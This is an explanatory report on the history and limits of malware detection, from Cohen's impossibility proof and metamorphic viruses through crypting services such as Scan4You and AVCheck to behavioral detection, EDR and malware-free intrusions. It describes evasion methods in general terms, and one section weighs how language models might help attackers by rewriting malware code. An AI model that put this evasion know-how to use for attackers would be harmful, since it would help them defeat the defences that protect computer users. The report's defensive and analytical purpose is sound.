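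No detector can correctly determine whether every program is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector, *D*, did exist. A virus writer could then build a program that runs *D* on itself and does the opposite of what the result implies. If *D* classifies the program as a virus, it exits without infecting anything, so it was not a virus. If *D* classifies it as harmless, it infects other files, so it was a virus. *D* is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop.

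Cohen extended the result to detection by behavior. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on the text it receives, so a perfect detector of its behavior would have to judge that text perfectly by its appearance, which he had just shown to be impossible. He also proved that no program can always determine whether two evolved forms of a program are equivalent, so there is no perfect test for whether one file is a variant of another.

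These proofs rule out only a detector that always finishes, gives an answer for every possible program, and never misses a virus or raises a false alarm. Avoiding just one kind of error is easy, since a scanner that called every file a virus would miss nothing, and one that called every file clean would raise no false alarms. Cohen suggested accepting some errors of each kind to catch a large number of viruses, and antivirus companies have always done this.

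### A virus that no detector recognizes without error

Cohen's theorem left open the possibility that, even if every scanner misses some virus, a company with a sample of that virus could write a perfect detector for it. Cohen wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme".

David Chess and Steve White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that this is not always so. The difference between the two theorems lies in the order of the claims:

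- Cohen: for every detector *A*, there is a virus *V* that *A* does not detect.
- Chess and White: there is a virus *V* that no detector *A* detects.

"An Undetectable Computer Virus" (2000) treats a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A detector for the virus must finish on every program and answer "yes" only for those in the set. The paper's example is a virus that replaces one of its own subroutines with a random program whenever it spreads. That random program could be any detector an antivirus company has written. The resulting program could then run the detector on itself and spread only if the answer is "no", so the detector would be wrong either way. The company can therefore have a sample of the virus, understand it completely, and still be unable to write a detector that is never wrong about it.

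The proof requires a virus that can take an unlimited number of forms. The random version needs an endless supply of random numbers. A second version instead counts through all possible programs, so it must store a number that can grow without limit. The theorem still holds if the detector is allowed to confuse *V* with some other virus, as long as it never flags an uninfected program.

Chess and White did not think their virus would be a practical problem. They wrote that it was "clearly not a remarkably viable virus", and the detector's failure was not serious either. If a scanner flags the paradoxical copy, which then exits without spreading, that is strictly speaking a false alarm, but no user would object. Every working scanner would also raise false alarms on an enormous number of harmless programs that nobody has ever written. In practice, a scanner needs to find all the working copies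 of a virus while flagging almost none of the harmless programs that exist on people's computers, and the theorem does not rule this out.

A few months after Chess and White presented their work at a conference, a virus writer known as Zombie published an article called "Undetectable Virus Technology" and released Zmist. Ször and Ferrie called Zmist one of the most complex viruses ever written, but they considered it comparatively easy to detect with the right tools.

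### How hard is a known virus of limited length?

Real scanners face a narrower problem than the one in these proofs, because they look for particular viruses of limited size on a known type of computer. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) showed that even this search can be extremely slow if the scanner must never make a mistake.

His proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one combination of values. With *N* variables there are 2^*N* combinations, which is more than a trillion for 40 variables. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for solving the problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. A method counts as fast if its running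 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the methods in general use, the worst-case time grows exponentially.

Spinellis imagined a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a marker that starts as "false". Each new generation tests one combination of values, switches the marker to "true" if that combination satisfies the formula, and advances the counter. For example, the formula "(*x* or *y*) and not *x*" is satisfied by only one of its four combinations, with *x* false and *y* true. After four generations, the virus has tested them all and its marker reads "true".

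Suppose a scanner finds a file with the same formula, a finished counter and a marker set to "true". The file is a real descendant of the virus only if some combination of values satisfies the formula. No combination satisfies "*x* and not *x*", so a file with that formula and a "true" marker is not a descendant. A scanner that could always identify descendants quickly could therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

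Spinellis pointed out that a scanner could avoid this problem by flagging every file with the virus's general structure, whatever its marker and counter contained. It would wrongly flag some files that the virus could never have produced, but people would hardly ever encounter one, and scanning time would grow only in proportion to the file's length.

Spinellis was more worried about the future. As viruses changed more of their code, scanners would have to rely on shorter patterns, while the amount of data to search kept growing. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files was likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so if the data were random, each would appear about four times. Short signatures had posed the same problem in 1990, on smaller disks. Spinellis asked, without answering, whether metamorphic viruses might eventually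 force scanners either to miss real infections or to flag many legitimate files.

### Limited time and memory

*Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) found that malware researchers routinely described their problems as undecidable, often without giving a proof. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it in every case. Undecidability results assume a machine with unlimited time and memory, which no attacker has, so they may be the wrong guide to real computers.

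They examined whether a program will ever unpack itself, that is, change its own instructions or run code that it has placed in memory. An emulator's control module has nearly the same task, which Nachenberg had compared to Turing's halting problem. If memory and running time are unlimited, the question is undecidable. If memory is limited, a program can always find the answer, but the method in the proof would take many times the age of the universe. If the running time is limited to a given number of steps, the problem is NP-complete.

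An exact answer could still take far too long, but NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and ordinary ones are often much easier. Bueno and colleagues compared malware analysis with checking computer chips, which also involves many such problems. In the early 1980s, programs that searched all possible states of a circuit could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements. Better search methods had since raised that to around 5,000, although the worst case was no easier.

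The theorems also give no reason to expect detection to fail at any particular time. Cohen's theorem was true throughout the 1990s, yet in that decade scanners went from missing Tequila for months to handling most polymorphic viruses routinely. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". How well detection works depends on which variants attackers can produce in practice and how many mistakes users will tolerate, and researchers have to measure both.

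### Commercial scanners against rewritten viruses

Scanners did poorly in early tests. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) made between 31 and 5,592 variants of each of eight viruses written in Visual Basic, including Melissa. They ran three up-to-date commercial scanners on the variants. All three scanners detected the eight originals.

For Melissa, one scanner missed 5% of the variants, another 87% and the third all of them. The same scanner could do well on one virus and badly on the next. Changing the names in a program or adding useless code caused fewer misses than changing the order in which its instructions were written or encoding part of it. Christodorescu and Jha thought the failures on reordered code were especially revealing, because a scanner can undo reordering by following the order in which the instructions run, whereas decoding text takes something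 like emulation.

They also inferred which parts of four viruses each scanner used as its signature. In five of the twelve scanner-virus pairs, the signature covered the whole virus, and the scanners missed 75 to 100% of the variants. With shorter signatures, they missed 5 to 85%. A long signature helps prevent false alarms but stops matching when any of the code it covers changes, so the poor results may partly reflect a choice that suited ordinary use.

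Industry tests did little to expose the weakness. The established laboratories certified only scanners that found every virus on a list of those known to be spreading and at least 90% of the others in their collections. A scanner could pass on these fixed samples and still miss a new variant of a virus it had recognized for years.

The study's limits matter for any comparison with AI-written variants. Christodorescu and Jha tested no harmless programs, so the results contain no false-alarm rates, and they warned readers not to use the figures to rank the scanners. They measured how each scanner handled variants its maker had never seen, but not how long the maker would take to catch up or whether anyone could have used the variants in a successful attack.

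### Statistical detection of virus families

Variants that share no fixed string may still have other features in common. IBM researchers had already used this idea to detect boot-sector viruses. According to Wong, they trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on about 50 short byte sequences that were common in infected boot sectors and rare in clean ones. It detected 80 to 85% of the viruses set aside for testing and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of clean boot sectors. IBM added the network to its antivirus product, where it identified about 75% of new boot-sector viruses.

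Metamorphic viruses were a natural next target because ready-made kits now let people with no programming skill produce them. A website for virus writers offered more than 150 generators of various kinds, and some could make differing variants from identical settings. *Hunting for metamorphic engines* (Wong and Stamp, 2006) used an index of similarity between two programs to measure how much such variants differed. Some kits disguised little, producing variants that were more similar to one another than unrelated utility programs were, at about 35%. Other variants differed so much that popular commercial scanners did not detect them.

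Wong and Stamp's main detector was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. Biologists use such models to recognize families of proteins that share a structure without being identical. The model moves between a small number of internal states, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts those probabilities until the instruction sequences of known members of a virus family become likely. The detector then calculates how likely the model is to produce an unknown program's instructions, and flags the program if that likelihood is above a threshold.

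Both this detector and a simpler one, based only on the similarity index, caught all the metamorphic viruses in the test set with very high accuracy. They could therefore recognize variants that a signature scanner would miss. Wong argues that members of a family must retain some similarities to do the same job. The similarities may also exist because the members all came from the same generator. In that case the model had learned to recognize the generator, much as scanners in 1992 came to recognize the Mutation Engine, and it might do worse against a different one.

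False alarms were the main obstacle to using such a detector on real computers. Wong trained 25 models on 200 viruses from one kit and tested them on 65 programs, some viruses and some harmless. Seven models separated the two groups perfectly. Most of the others detected over 90% of the viruses, with false alarms on less than 10% of the harmless programs. Even a perfect score on such a small sample is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If all 65 programs had been harmless and none had caused an alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as 4.5%, at 95% confidence. On a computer with 5,000 programs, that would mean about 225 false alarms.

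## How criminal services made unique files routine, 2003 to 2025

Antivirus researchers could obtain virus kits and mutation engines as easily as virus writers could. The Mutation Engine copied itself into every file it infected, so a researcher could study the whole generator from one infected file. Criminals later removed this weakness by keeping the mutation code on their own servers and sending out only the files it produced.

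Virus Bulletin's *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables* (2007) describes this arrangement, known as server-based or server-side polymorphism, in files made with a packer called Tibs. The files were polymorphic in the usual sense, but they could not generate further variants because they did not contain the engine. Anyone who requested the file from the server at two times received two different versions.

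Analysts could still collect these files, but they had to guess what else the engine might produce. A server's operator could also replace the engine whenever a scanner began to recognize its output. But emulation could in principle still expose the encrypted program inside each file, and new variants now depended on a server that defenders might block or shut down.

### The Storm worm

Storm, the best-known example, took its name from the subject line of an early 2007 email about a deadly storm in Europe. It spread largely by tricking users into installing it, though people called it a worm. It then added the users' computers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

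Virus Bulletin's *Storm e-card malware keeps on coming* (2007) describes a wave of emails in August 2007 that claimed a friend or relative had sent a greeting card. A link in the emails led to a hijacked computer, which tried to exploit flaws in the visitor's software or offered the malware for download. The operators regularly repacked the malware file on the server, and analysts had found tens of thousands of unique variants.

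Reports differ on how often the Storm Worm's code changed. Schneier (2007) wrote in *The Storm Worm* that it changed about every 30 minutes. Dark Reading's *Storm Darkens Christmas, Takes Aim at New Year's* reports that the security company Prevx counted 166 repacked versions in ten hours, or one every 3.6 minutes. Computerwoche's *RSA* gives a total of more than 40,000 variants. Reaching that total would take over two years at the slower rate and 100 days at the faster one, so the 30-minute figure probably describes only one period or one part of the operation.

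Each Storm variant circulated in a short burst and had often disappeared by the time a signature for it was ready. Tequila had benefited from months of poor detection in 1991, but a Storm variant only had to evade detection until its burst ended.

Storm's success had causes besides repacking. According to Schneier, its operators also kept changing the bait, from PDF spam to e-cards and YouTube invitations, and hid their control servers behind constantly changing network addresses.

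### Buying infected computers by the thousand

By 2010 a criminal could pay other people to do much of this work. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) studied services that installed a customer's program on as many computers as the customer paid for. Twelve of the 20 most common malware families on one security company's list from mid-2010 used such services.

The customer supplied the malware, such as a spam program or fake antivirus software. Affiliates of the service infected computers with a small downloader, which they might bundle with a harmless program on a file-sharing network. The downloader then fetched the customer's malware, and the affiliate earned a commission. Customers paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in the countries most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest countries, mostly in Asia.

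Antivirus software could stop any program in this chain, so both customers and services used packers sold by third parties. Customers usually disguised their own malware, while the service packed a downloader for each affiliate and checked that antivirus products did not detect it. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues) describes the third-party tools that malware authors often used to pack, obfuscate or encrypt their files as "inexpensive or free".

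Caballero and colleagues infiltrated four services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the downloaders and repeatedly requested malware, without installing it on anyone's computer. They collected 1,060,895 files, of which only 9,153 were distinct, largely because the programs made requests so often and from up to 15 countries at once. They ran the files in a closed network and sorted them into families by their traffic.

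In August 2010, customers repacked a family every 11 days on average. For the ten most downloaded families, the average was 6.5 days, but individual families differed greatly. The table shows six of the ten.

| Family | Purpose | Distinct files in August 2010 | Average days before a new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus software | 100 | 0.37 |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.76 |
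| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.12 |
| Gleishug | Fraudulent clicks on advertisements | 15 | 3.57 |
| Nuseek | Fraudulent clicks on advertisements | 2 | 14.08 |
| An unnamed family | Unknown | 1 | 28.22 |

The average of 6.5 days overstates the typical time between repacks because it includes a family that used a single file for the whole period. The median for the ten families is about 2.9 days.

One service, Zlob, repacked its downloader on request. Caballero and colleagues asked for the same affiliate's downloader 27 times in a row and received 27 working files, all the same size but each with a different hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes.

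A unique file for every request was therefore possible by early 2011, yet most customers of these services kept using the same file for days. Repacking may have been expensive or inconvenient. A file that lasted a few days may also have been good enough for their business, in which case more variants would have been worth little to them.

The malware's network traffic changed more slowly than its files. Traffic patterns identified in August matched 92% of that month's downloads, and still matched 86% in September and 77% in October. The patterns matched only 36% of the distinct files, but much of the rest could have come from a few unidentified programs that their owners repacked often.

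### Testing a disguise before using it

Criminals also wanted to know whether antivirus products would detect a disguised file before they used it. Some malware developers used VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products, to find out. But free scanning sites often pass files on to antivirus companies, which can then write signatures to detect them, so pay-per-install services told their customers and affiliates to avoid such sites.

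Counter-antivirus services sold the same kind of check with a promise of secrecy. One of the largest, Scan4You, started in 2009. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, Scan4You charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, which is 0.03 cents a scan for a subscriber who used them all.

Scan4You had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One user, the developer of the Citadel malware toolkit, built Scan4You's checks into the kit. Criminals used Citadel to infect more than 11 million computers, with over $500 million in fraud-related losses. These figures do not show how much the testing contributed, since Citadel might have done much of the same damage without it.

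Testing malware was a small expense for criminals. Trend Micro estimated that Scan4You, which sold these tests, could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, far less than criminals could make from bank fraud.

Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the arrest of two main suspects. Trend Micro could see some of the web addresses that customers of Scan4You and similar services checked, and it found no considerable growth at the largest remaining competitor. It concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had apparently stopped using these services. This evidence is indirect because it covers checks of web addresses, not malware files. Customers may also have moved to private tools that Trend Micro could not observe.

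### The AVCheck seizure

The police closed another large service, AVCheck, in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that the authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four web domains and their server on 27 May. Investigators had made undercover purchases from the sites, some of which sold crypting services. Court documents allege that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups.

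The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. Dutch police set up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users. The authorities also obtained its database, according to SecurityWeek, so the operation could lead to further arrests even if other sellers replaced AVCheck.

No one has published a measurement of the seizure's effect on attacks. The official statements came within days, too early to show any effect. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the antivirus company found 7% more malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025 than in the previous year. Only the last five months of that period followed the seizure, and the number of files is weak evidence of whether criminals found them harder to test.

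### Files found on only one computer

Most malware, counted by file, was already unique by the time of these seizures. Li and colleagues used data from consenting customers of Symantec's Norton software and found that 75% of known malware files appeared on exactly one computer in 2012, rising to 86% by 2015. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) puts the share at about 96% of the malware files that its antivirus software detected and blocked. The two companies had different customers and methods, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the share kept rising.

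Harmless files are often unique too. Li and colleagues studied program files on 100 million computers over 12 months and found that 94% of them appeared on only one machine each. Among these, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Microsoft's .NET software, for instance, compiles programs to suit the individual computer, and some products put a serial number into their files. This is a problem for reputation systems, which treat rare files as suspect.

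However, when Li and colleagues examined 800 malware families from eight months of 2014, they found that 60% never used unique files. Only 31% spread exclusively as unique files, but those families accounted for over 80% of all the unique malicious files.

Suppose one malware family puts the same file on 900 computers, and another puts a different file on each of 100 other computers. Of the 101 malicious files, 99% are on only one computer each, but only 10% of the infected computers have one of these unique files.

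### What the daily totals include

Daily totals of new files are even harder to interpret. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) and *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) examine what such totals contain. The table shows their totals alongside Kaspersky's.

| Source | Period | Files included | Files per day |
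|---|---|---|---|
| Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues | 18 November 2015 | All files new to one security company | 1.26 million |
| van Liebergen and colleagues | 19 November to 20 December 2021 | All files new to VirusTotal | 1.03 million on average |
| Kaspersky | November 2024 to October 2025 | Malicious files found by Kaspersky | 500,000 on average |

The drop from row to row does not show that malware declined, because the first two numbers include harmless files and each source collected files differently. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues also deliberately chose a busy day.

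About 265,000 of the files from that day, or 21%, were parts of computer firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. VirusTotal had recently launched a service to analyze firmware and was uploading it in bulk. Only 172,612 files were Windows programs of the kind the team wanted to study. Based on antivirus labels, 69% of these belonged to 1,057 families, and two of them, Allaple and Virut, made up 41%.

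Both families were over ten years old. Allaple is a worm that makes many different copies of itself on each computer. Virut infects other programs, and every program it infects counts as another malicious file. Much of the daily total therefore came from old malware that generated new variants by itself, and that part of the total is not evidence of demand for crypters.

Automatic analysis left about 26,000 programs unexplained. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated from samples checked by human analysts that between 5,400 and 7,600 of these were malicious, or about half a percent of the day's 1.26 million files.

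The number of files in a family is also a poor guide to how many computers it reaches. In 2021 the largest family on VirusTotal, Berbew, had 19.4 million files. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's files with records from tens of millions of computers protected by one security company, and found Berbew on fewer than 2,000 of those computers. Another family, Dotsetupio, had only 198 files in the comparison but appeared on 1.1 million computers.

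That comparison probably understates Berbew's reach, because it covered only files that appeared in both datasets, and a family that makes a new file on each computer will have few of those. Dotsetupio was also unwanted software, a milder category than malware, and developers of such software could pay for distribution. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that they paid commercial install networks between $0.10 and $1.50 per installation.

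Antivirus products still detected many new files. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that at least one product flagged 47% of new files on their first scan, and at least four flagged 41%. The rest included many harmless files. Only 0.3% of the new files in their year of data had no detections at first and at least four later, with a median delay of seven days. They considered the 0.3% a conservative estimate because they had only one scan report for 82% of files.

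Fresh malware evaded antivirus products more often in *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019), which examined malicious files captured on company networks. At the time of capture, antivirus products failed to detect 1,318 of 2,763 files, and nobody had yet submitted 514 of them to VirusTotal. Timing may explain part of the difference, because files typically reached VirusTotal a few hours after they appeared on users' computers. A new file could therefore give an attacker a brief advantage.

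None of these totals measures successful attacks. During one month at the end of 2021, the security company's software raised alerts about 1.9 million malicious files on 905,000 computers. An alert may mean the software stopped the file in time, and malware that escapes detection raises no alert.

### The baseline for language models

Years before language models could write working malware, a paying customer could obtain a unique file, test it privately against scanners and have someone else install it on thousands of computers. That is the baseline for measuring AI uplift to such a customer. A model that produces a different file on every request only matches what Zlob offered its affiliates in 2011.

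A model could still improve on this baseline in other ways. Unlike a packer, it can rewrite the program itself, which may defeat emulation. A model may also help people who cannot find a crypter seller or do not trust one. Police can seize a server like AVCheck's, but they have no comparable way to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

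## The move from signatures to behavioral detection, 1996 to 2026

A program has to run to do damage, and each time it opens a file, sends a message or starts another program, it makes a request to the operating system known as a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed detecting intrusions from these calls, whatever the program's code looked like. They modeled their approach on the immune system, which can recognize new foreign particles because they differ from the body's own cells.

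### Normal behavior as a list of short sequences

A complex program rarely makes the same long series of system calls twice, but the order varies much less over short stretches because the calls sit at fixed places in the code. Forrest and colleagues recorded which calls followed which within a short window while a program worked normally. They then watched the program again and counted the pairs missing from the record.

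Their example pairs each of eight consecutive calls with up to three calls that follow it, which gives 18 pairs. Replacing one call produced four pairs that were not in the record, a mismatch rate of 4 out of 18, or 22%.

The main experiment used sendmail, a Unix mail program. Sending 112 varied test messages generated over 1.5 million calls, but about 1,500 entries were enough to describe those calls with a window of six. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, since 5 to 32% of their sequences were abnormal by its standard. Attacks on sendmail were less obvious. Successful attacks made 0.3% to 4.2% of sequences abnormal, while a harmless fault in which two accounts kept forwarding each other the same email made 1.8% abnormal. A threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would have flagged the fault too. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and had not yet tried the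 method on a mail server in everyday use.

They also expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, because every program would still behave normally.

### Behavior blockers and why they sold poorly

Antivirus companies mostly listed bad behavior instead of recording good behavior. Nachenberg described these products, called behavior blockers, in a 2002 article for Symantec. A blocker sits between programs and the operating system and can block a request before it takes effect. It may watch for programs that alter other programs, format a disk, change the startup settings or use the email software to send program files.

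Nachenberg thought that there were trillions of ways to disguise a virus's instructions, but that every version would eventually have to make a well-defined request to the operating system. This is why behavioral detection can still recognize rewritten ransomware when it starts overwriting documents.

To evade behavioral detection, an attacker has to change what the program does, or at least how it does it. This is sometimes possible, because there is often more than one way to achieve the same result, but the change can make the attack less effective. Ransomware that overwrote one document an hour might go unnoticed for a long time, but it would give the attacker little leverage to demand a ransom.

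Some blockers let an administrator forbid a type of request altogether, which stopped harmless programs as readily as malicious ones. Others used rules written by experts, which might, for example, refuse a program access to system files only if it had already changed the startup settings. These rules caused fewer false alarms, but each was still a fixed pattern, made up of actions instead of bytes, so an attacker who knew the rule could try to avoid it.

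Few companies bought these behavior blockers. Nachenberg blamed false alarms, the work of setup, slower computers, and vendors who defended against threats that hardly existed. He knew of only a handful of malicious Java and ActiveX programs in circulation, yet several companies sold blockers for them. A blocker also had to let malware start running, and a virus might scramble a user's files before it did anything the blocker recognized. The year before, Ször and Ferrie had written in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that behavior blocking "never managed to take over the popularity" of scanners. Some DOS viruses had beaten it, and people wrongly concluded that the approach was useless. All three men worked for a company that sold scanners, though Nachenberg was arguing for behavior blocking.

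### One real attack among a million events

False alarms are a worse problem for behavioral detection than for signatures, because a computer performs far more actions in a day than it has files. If a company's computers produce one million events a day and one of them belongs to a real attack, a detector with a 90% chance of catching that event that wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day.

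false alarms per day = 999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

expected true alarms per day = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

share of alerts that are real = 0.9 ÷ (100 + 0.9) ≈ 0.9%

The detector correctly clears 99.99% of harmless events, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are real attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to about 1%, while reducing false alarms to one per million events would raise it to 47%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate while still catching at least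 half of the intrusions, and expected that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

Defenders can make a larger share of their alerts real by waiting for a second suspicious sign before raising one. If a second check flags 90% of the real attacks caught by the first and only 1% of its false alarms, the company in the example gets one false alarm and 0.81 real ones a day, so 45% of its alerts are real. But it misses 19% of attacks instead of 10%. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the two checks' mistakes as independent. A software installer, for instance, may change the startup settings, write to system folders and contact a server within the same minute, which can trigger both checks.

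Analysts at CrowdStrike's managed service work from more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International (2026). That is roughly 140,000 leads for each notification. A lead is only a reason to look further, and many leads may belong to one incident, so this ratio is not a false-alarm rate. Still, very few companies could do this sorting on their own.

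### Reputation, classifiers and EDR

As more computers stayed connected to the internet, security companies could compare what they saw on one machine with what they saw on millions of others. Reputation systems judge a file largely by its history. Symantec describes a model that links program files to the users who have them and rates each file. The company's security products receive this rating along with the file's age and how common it is. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested such a system on a network of a billion files and computers. Google built one for downloads in its browser, and *CAMP* (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) reported that it served 200 million users and detected about five million malware downloads a month, with an accuracy of nearly 99%. An error rate of 1% would be far too high for a detector that judges a million events a day, but a browser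 judges only downloads, which are much rarer.

Reputation systems turn polymorphism into a disadvantage for the attacker, because a file that is different on every computer has no history. But rarity alone does not show that a file is malicious. Most of the unique files that Li and colleagues counted were harmless, so a product that blocked every unknown file would mostly block harmless ones.

Attackers can evade detection by hiding malicious code in software that people already trust. A North Korean group used this method to steal $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, which CrowdStrike calls the largest single theft ever reported.

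Machine-learning classifiers learn from large collections of harmless and malicious examples. IBM's neural network for detecting boot-sector viruses was an early one. Later classifiers could also use a file's structure, its origin or the requests it makes when it runs. To evade a classifier, an attacker has to change whatever it relies on, usually without knowing what that is. A classifier trained only on the code's appearance may miss a thoroughly rewritten file, but one trained on behavior has the same advantage as a behavior blocker.

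Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also records which program started which, what files they touched and where they connected, so it can flag a chain of steps that would each look innocent alone. Analysts can search this record later, when they learn of an attack they missed. They can also use the software to cut an infected computer off from the network.

| Method | What it observes | What an attacker must change to escape |
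|---|---|---|
| Signature scanner | Bytes or text in the file | The part of the file that the signature matches |
| Behavior blocker | Requests to the operating system | What the program does, or in what order |
| Reputation | How common and how old a file is, and who has it | The file's standing, for example by hiding in trusted software; a unique file makes this worse |
| Machine-learning classifier | Features it has learned from examples | Those features, which may survive a rewrite |
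| EDR | Linked activity across a whole computer | The course of the attack, or where it takes place |

### How attackers adapted

Many intruders now log in with an employee's account and use software that is already on the computer or that administrators commonly install. CrowdStrike describes a 2025 attack on an American law firm in which the intruder persuaded an employee to grant access through an ordinary remote-help program. Within three minutes, the intruder had tried to copy files out with a common file-transfer program, been blocked by the firewall, and switched to a well-known cloud storage service. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the copying was finished. None of the programs CrowdStrike describes was malware, so there was no malicious file for a signature to match or a crypter to disguise.

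To detect this kind of intrusion, defenders have to decide whether a person has a good reason for doing something they are allowed to do. Companies' own AI agents may be making that harder. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that activity by AI agents on its customers' systems was producing 2.5 times as many leads as activity by people, and that analysts were finding it harder to tell malicious activity from what the agents were supposed to do. In terms of the worked example, the agents add harmless events that look odd.

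Other intruders attack the monitoring itself. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes skilled groups that clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can leave investigators unable to tell what was taken. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, advises companies to send logs immediately to a separate store and to raise an alarm if the logs stop arriving, because this can mean an intruder is switching off security controls. An attacker who disables security software therefore risks being detected for doing so.

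The third adaptation is to avoid monitored computers. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026), ransomware groups minimize their contact with these computers by looking for unmanaged machines, encrypting files remotely, and in many cases running the ransomware only on the servers that host a company's virtual machines.

### What "malware-free" means

CrowdStrike's figures show these changes over several years. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another in the same organization. The averages below cover criminal groups.

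| Year | Detections classed as malware-free | Average breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51% | not given |
| 2021 | 62% | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 71% | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 75% | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 79% | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 82% | 29 minutes |

An attack labeled "malware-free" may still involve malware. The security firm Nomios quotes an older CrowdStrike definition, under which an attack is malware-free if its initial tactic wrote no file or part of a file to disk. That would include malicious code that runs only in memory, and an attack that began with a stolen password and ended with ransomware. If CrowdStrike still counts this way, the 82% describes how attacks begin, and the intruders may have used malware later. Mandiant's investigators still find malware, and the two families they met most often in 2025 were a downloader and the Akira ransomware.

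A rising share of malware-free detections is also compatible with very different trends in the number of attacks. Suppose CrowdStrike made 100 detections in 2020, 49 of which involved malware. The malware-free share would reach 82% if malware-free detections grew from 51 to 223 while those with malware stayed at 49, or if malware-free detections stayed at 51 while those with malware fell to 11. Part of the rise may also come from better monitoring, since a company cannot count stolen-password intrusions until it can detect them.

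The breakout times matter because alerts wait in a queue. If an analyst at the company in the worked example spends ten minutes on each of about 100 alerts, the queue takes nearly 17 hours to clear, and a real alert at a random place in it waits about eight hours on average. By then the average criminal intruder of 2025 would long since have reached a second computer, so even a correct alert could come too late. Automatic blocking is faster, but each false alarm may then interrupt someone's work.

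### How intruders get in and how long they stay

Exploits of software flaws began 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and were the most common way in for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, came second at 11%. Next were prior compromise, where another group had already broken in, at 10%, and stolen credentials at 9% (SecurityWeek, 2026). Email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. These percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify the route (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026).

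Disguised files are most obviously useful in email phishing, which was the smallest of the five categories, but they can also matter in other attacks. Thirty percent of ransomware cases began with a prior compromise, and the group responsible for that compromise often got in through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, which can deliver malware. Attackers may also install malware after an exploit succeeds.

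Newer figures suggest a further shift toward attacks on people and accounts. CrowdStrike saw twice as many voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Monthly attempts at device-code phishing, which tricks people into approving an attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page, rose fifteenfold in half a year. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's overall intrusion count grew about 4%, versus 27% the year before, but the two rates are not comparable because the company had widened its analysis to include automated attacks.

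Mandiant reports dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. The global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers. Mandiant thinks the number of these cases probably explains the rise. If so, the overall median could have risen without any one type of intrusion becoming harder to detect.

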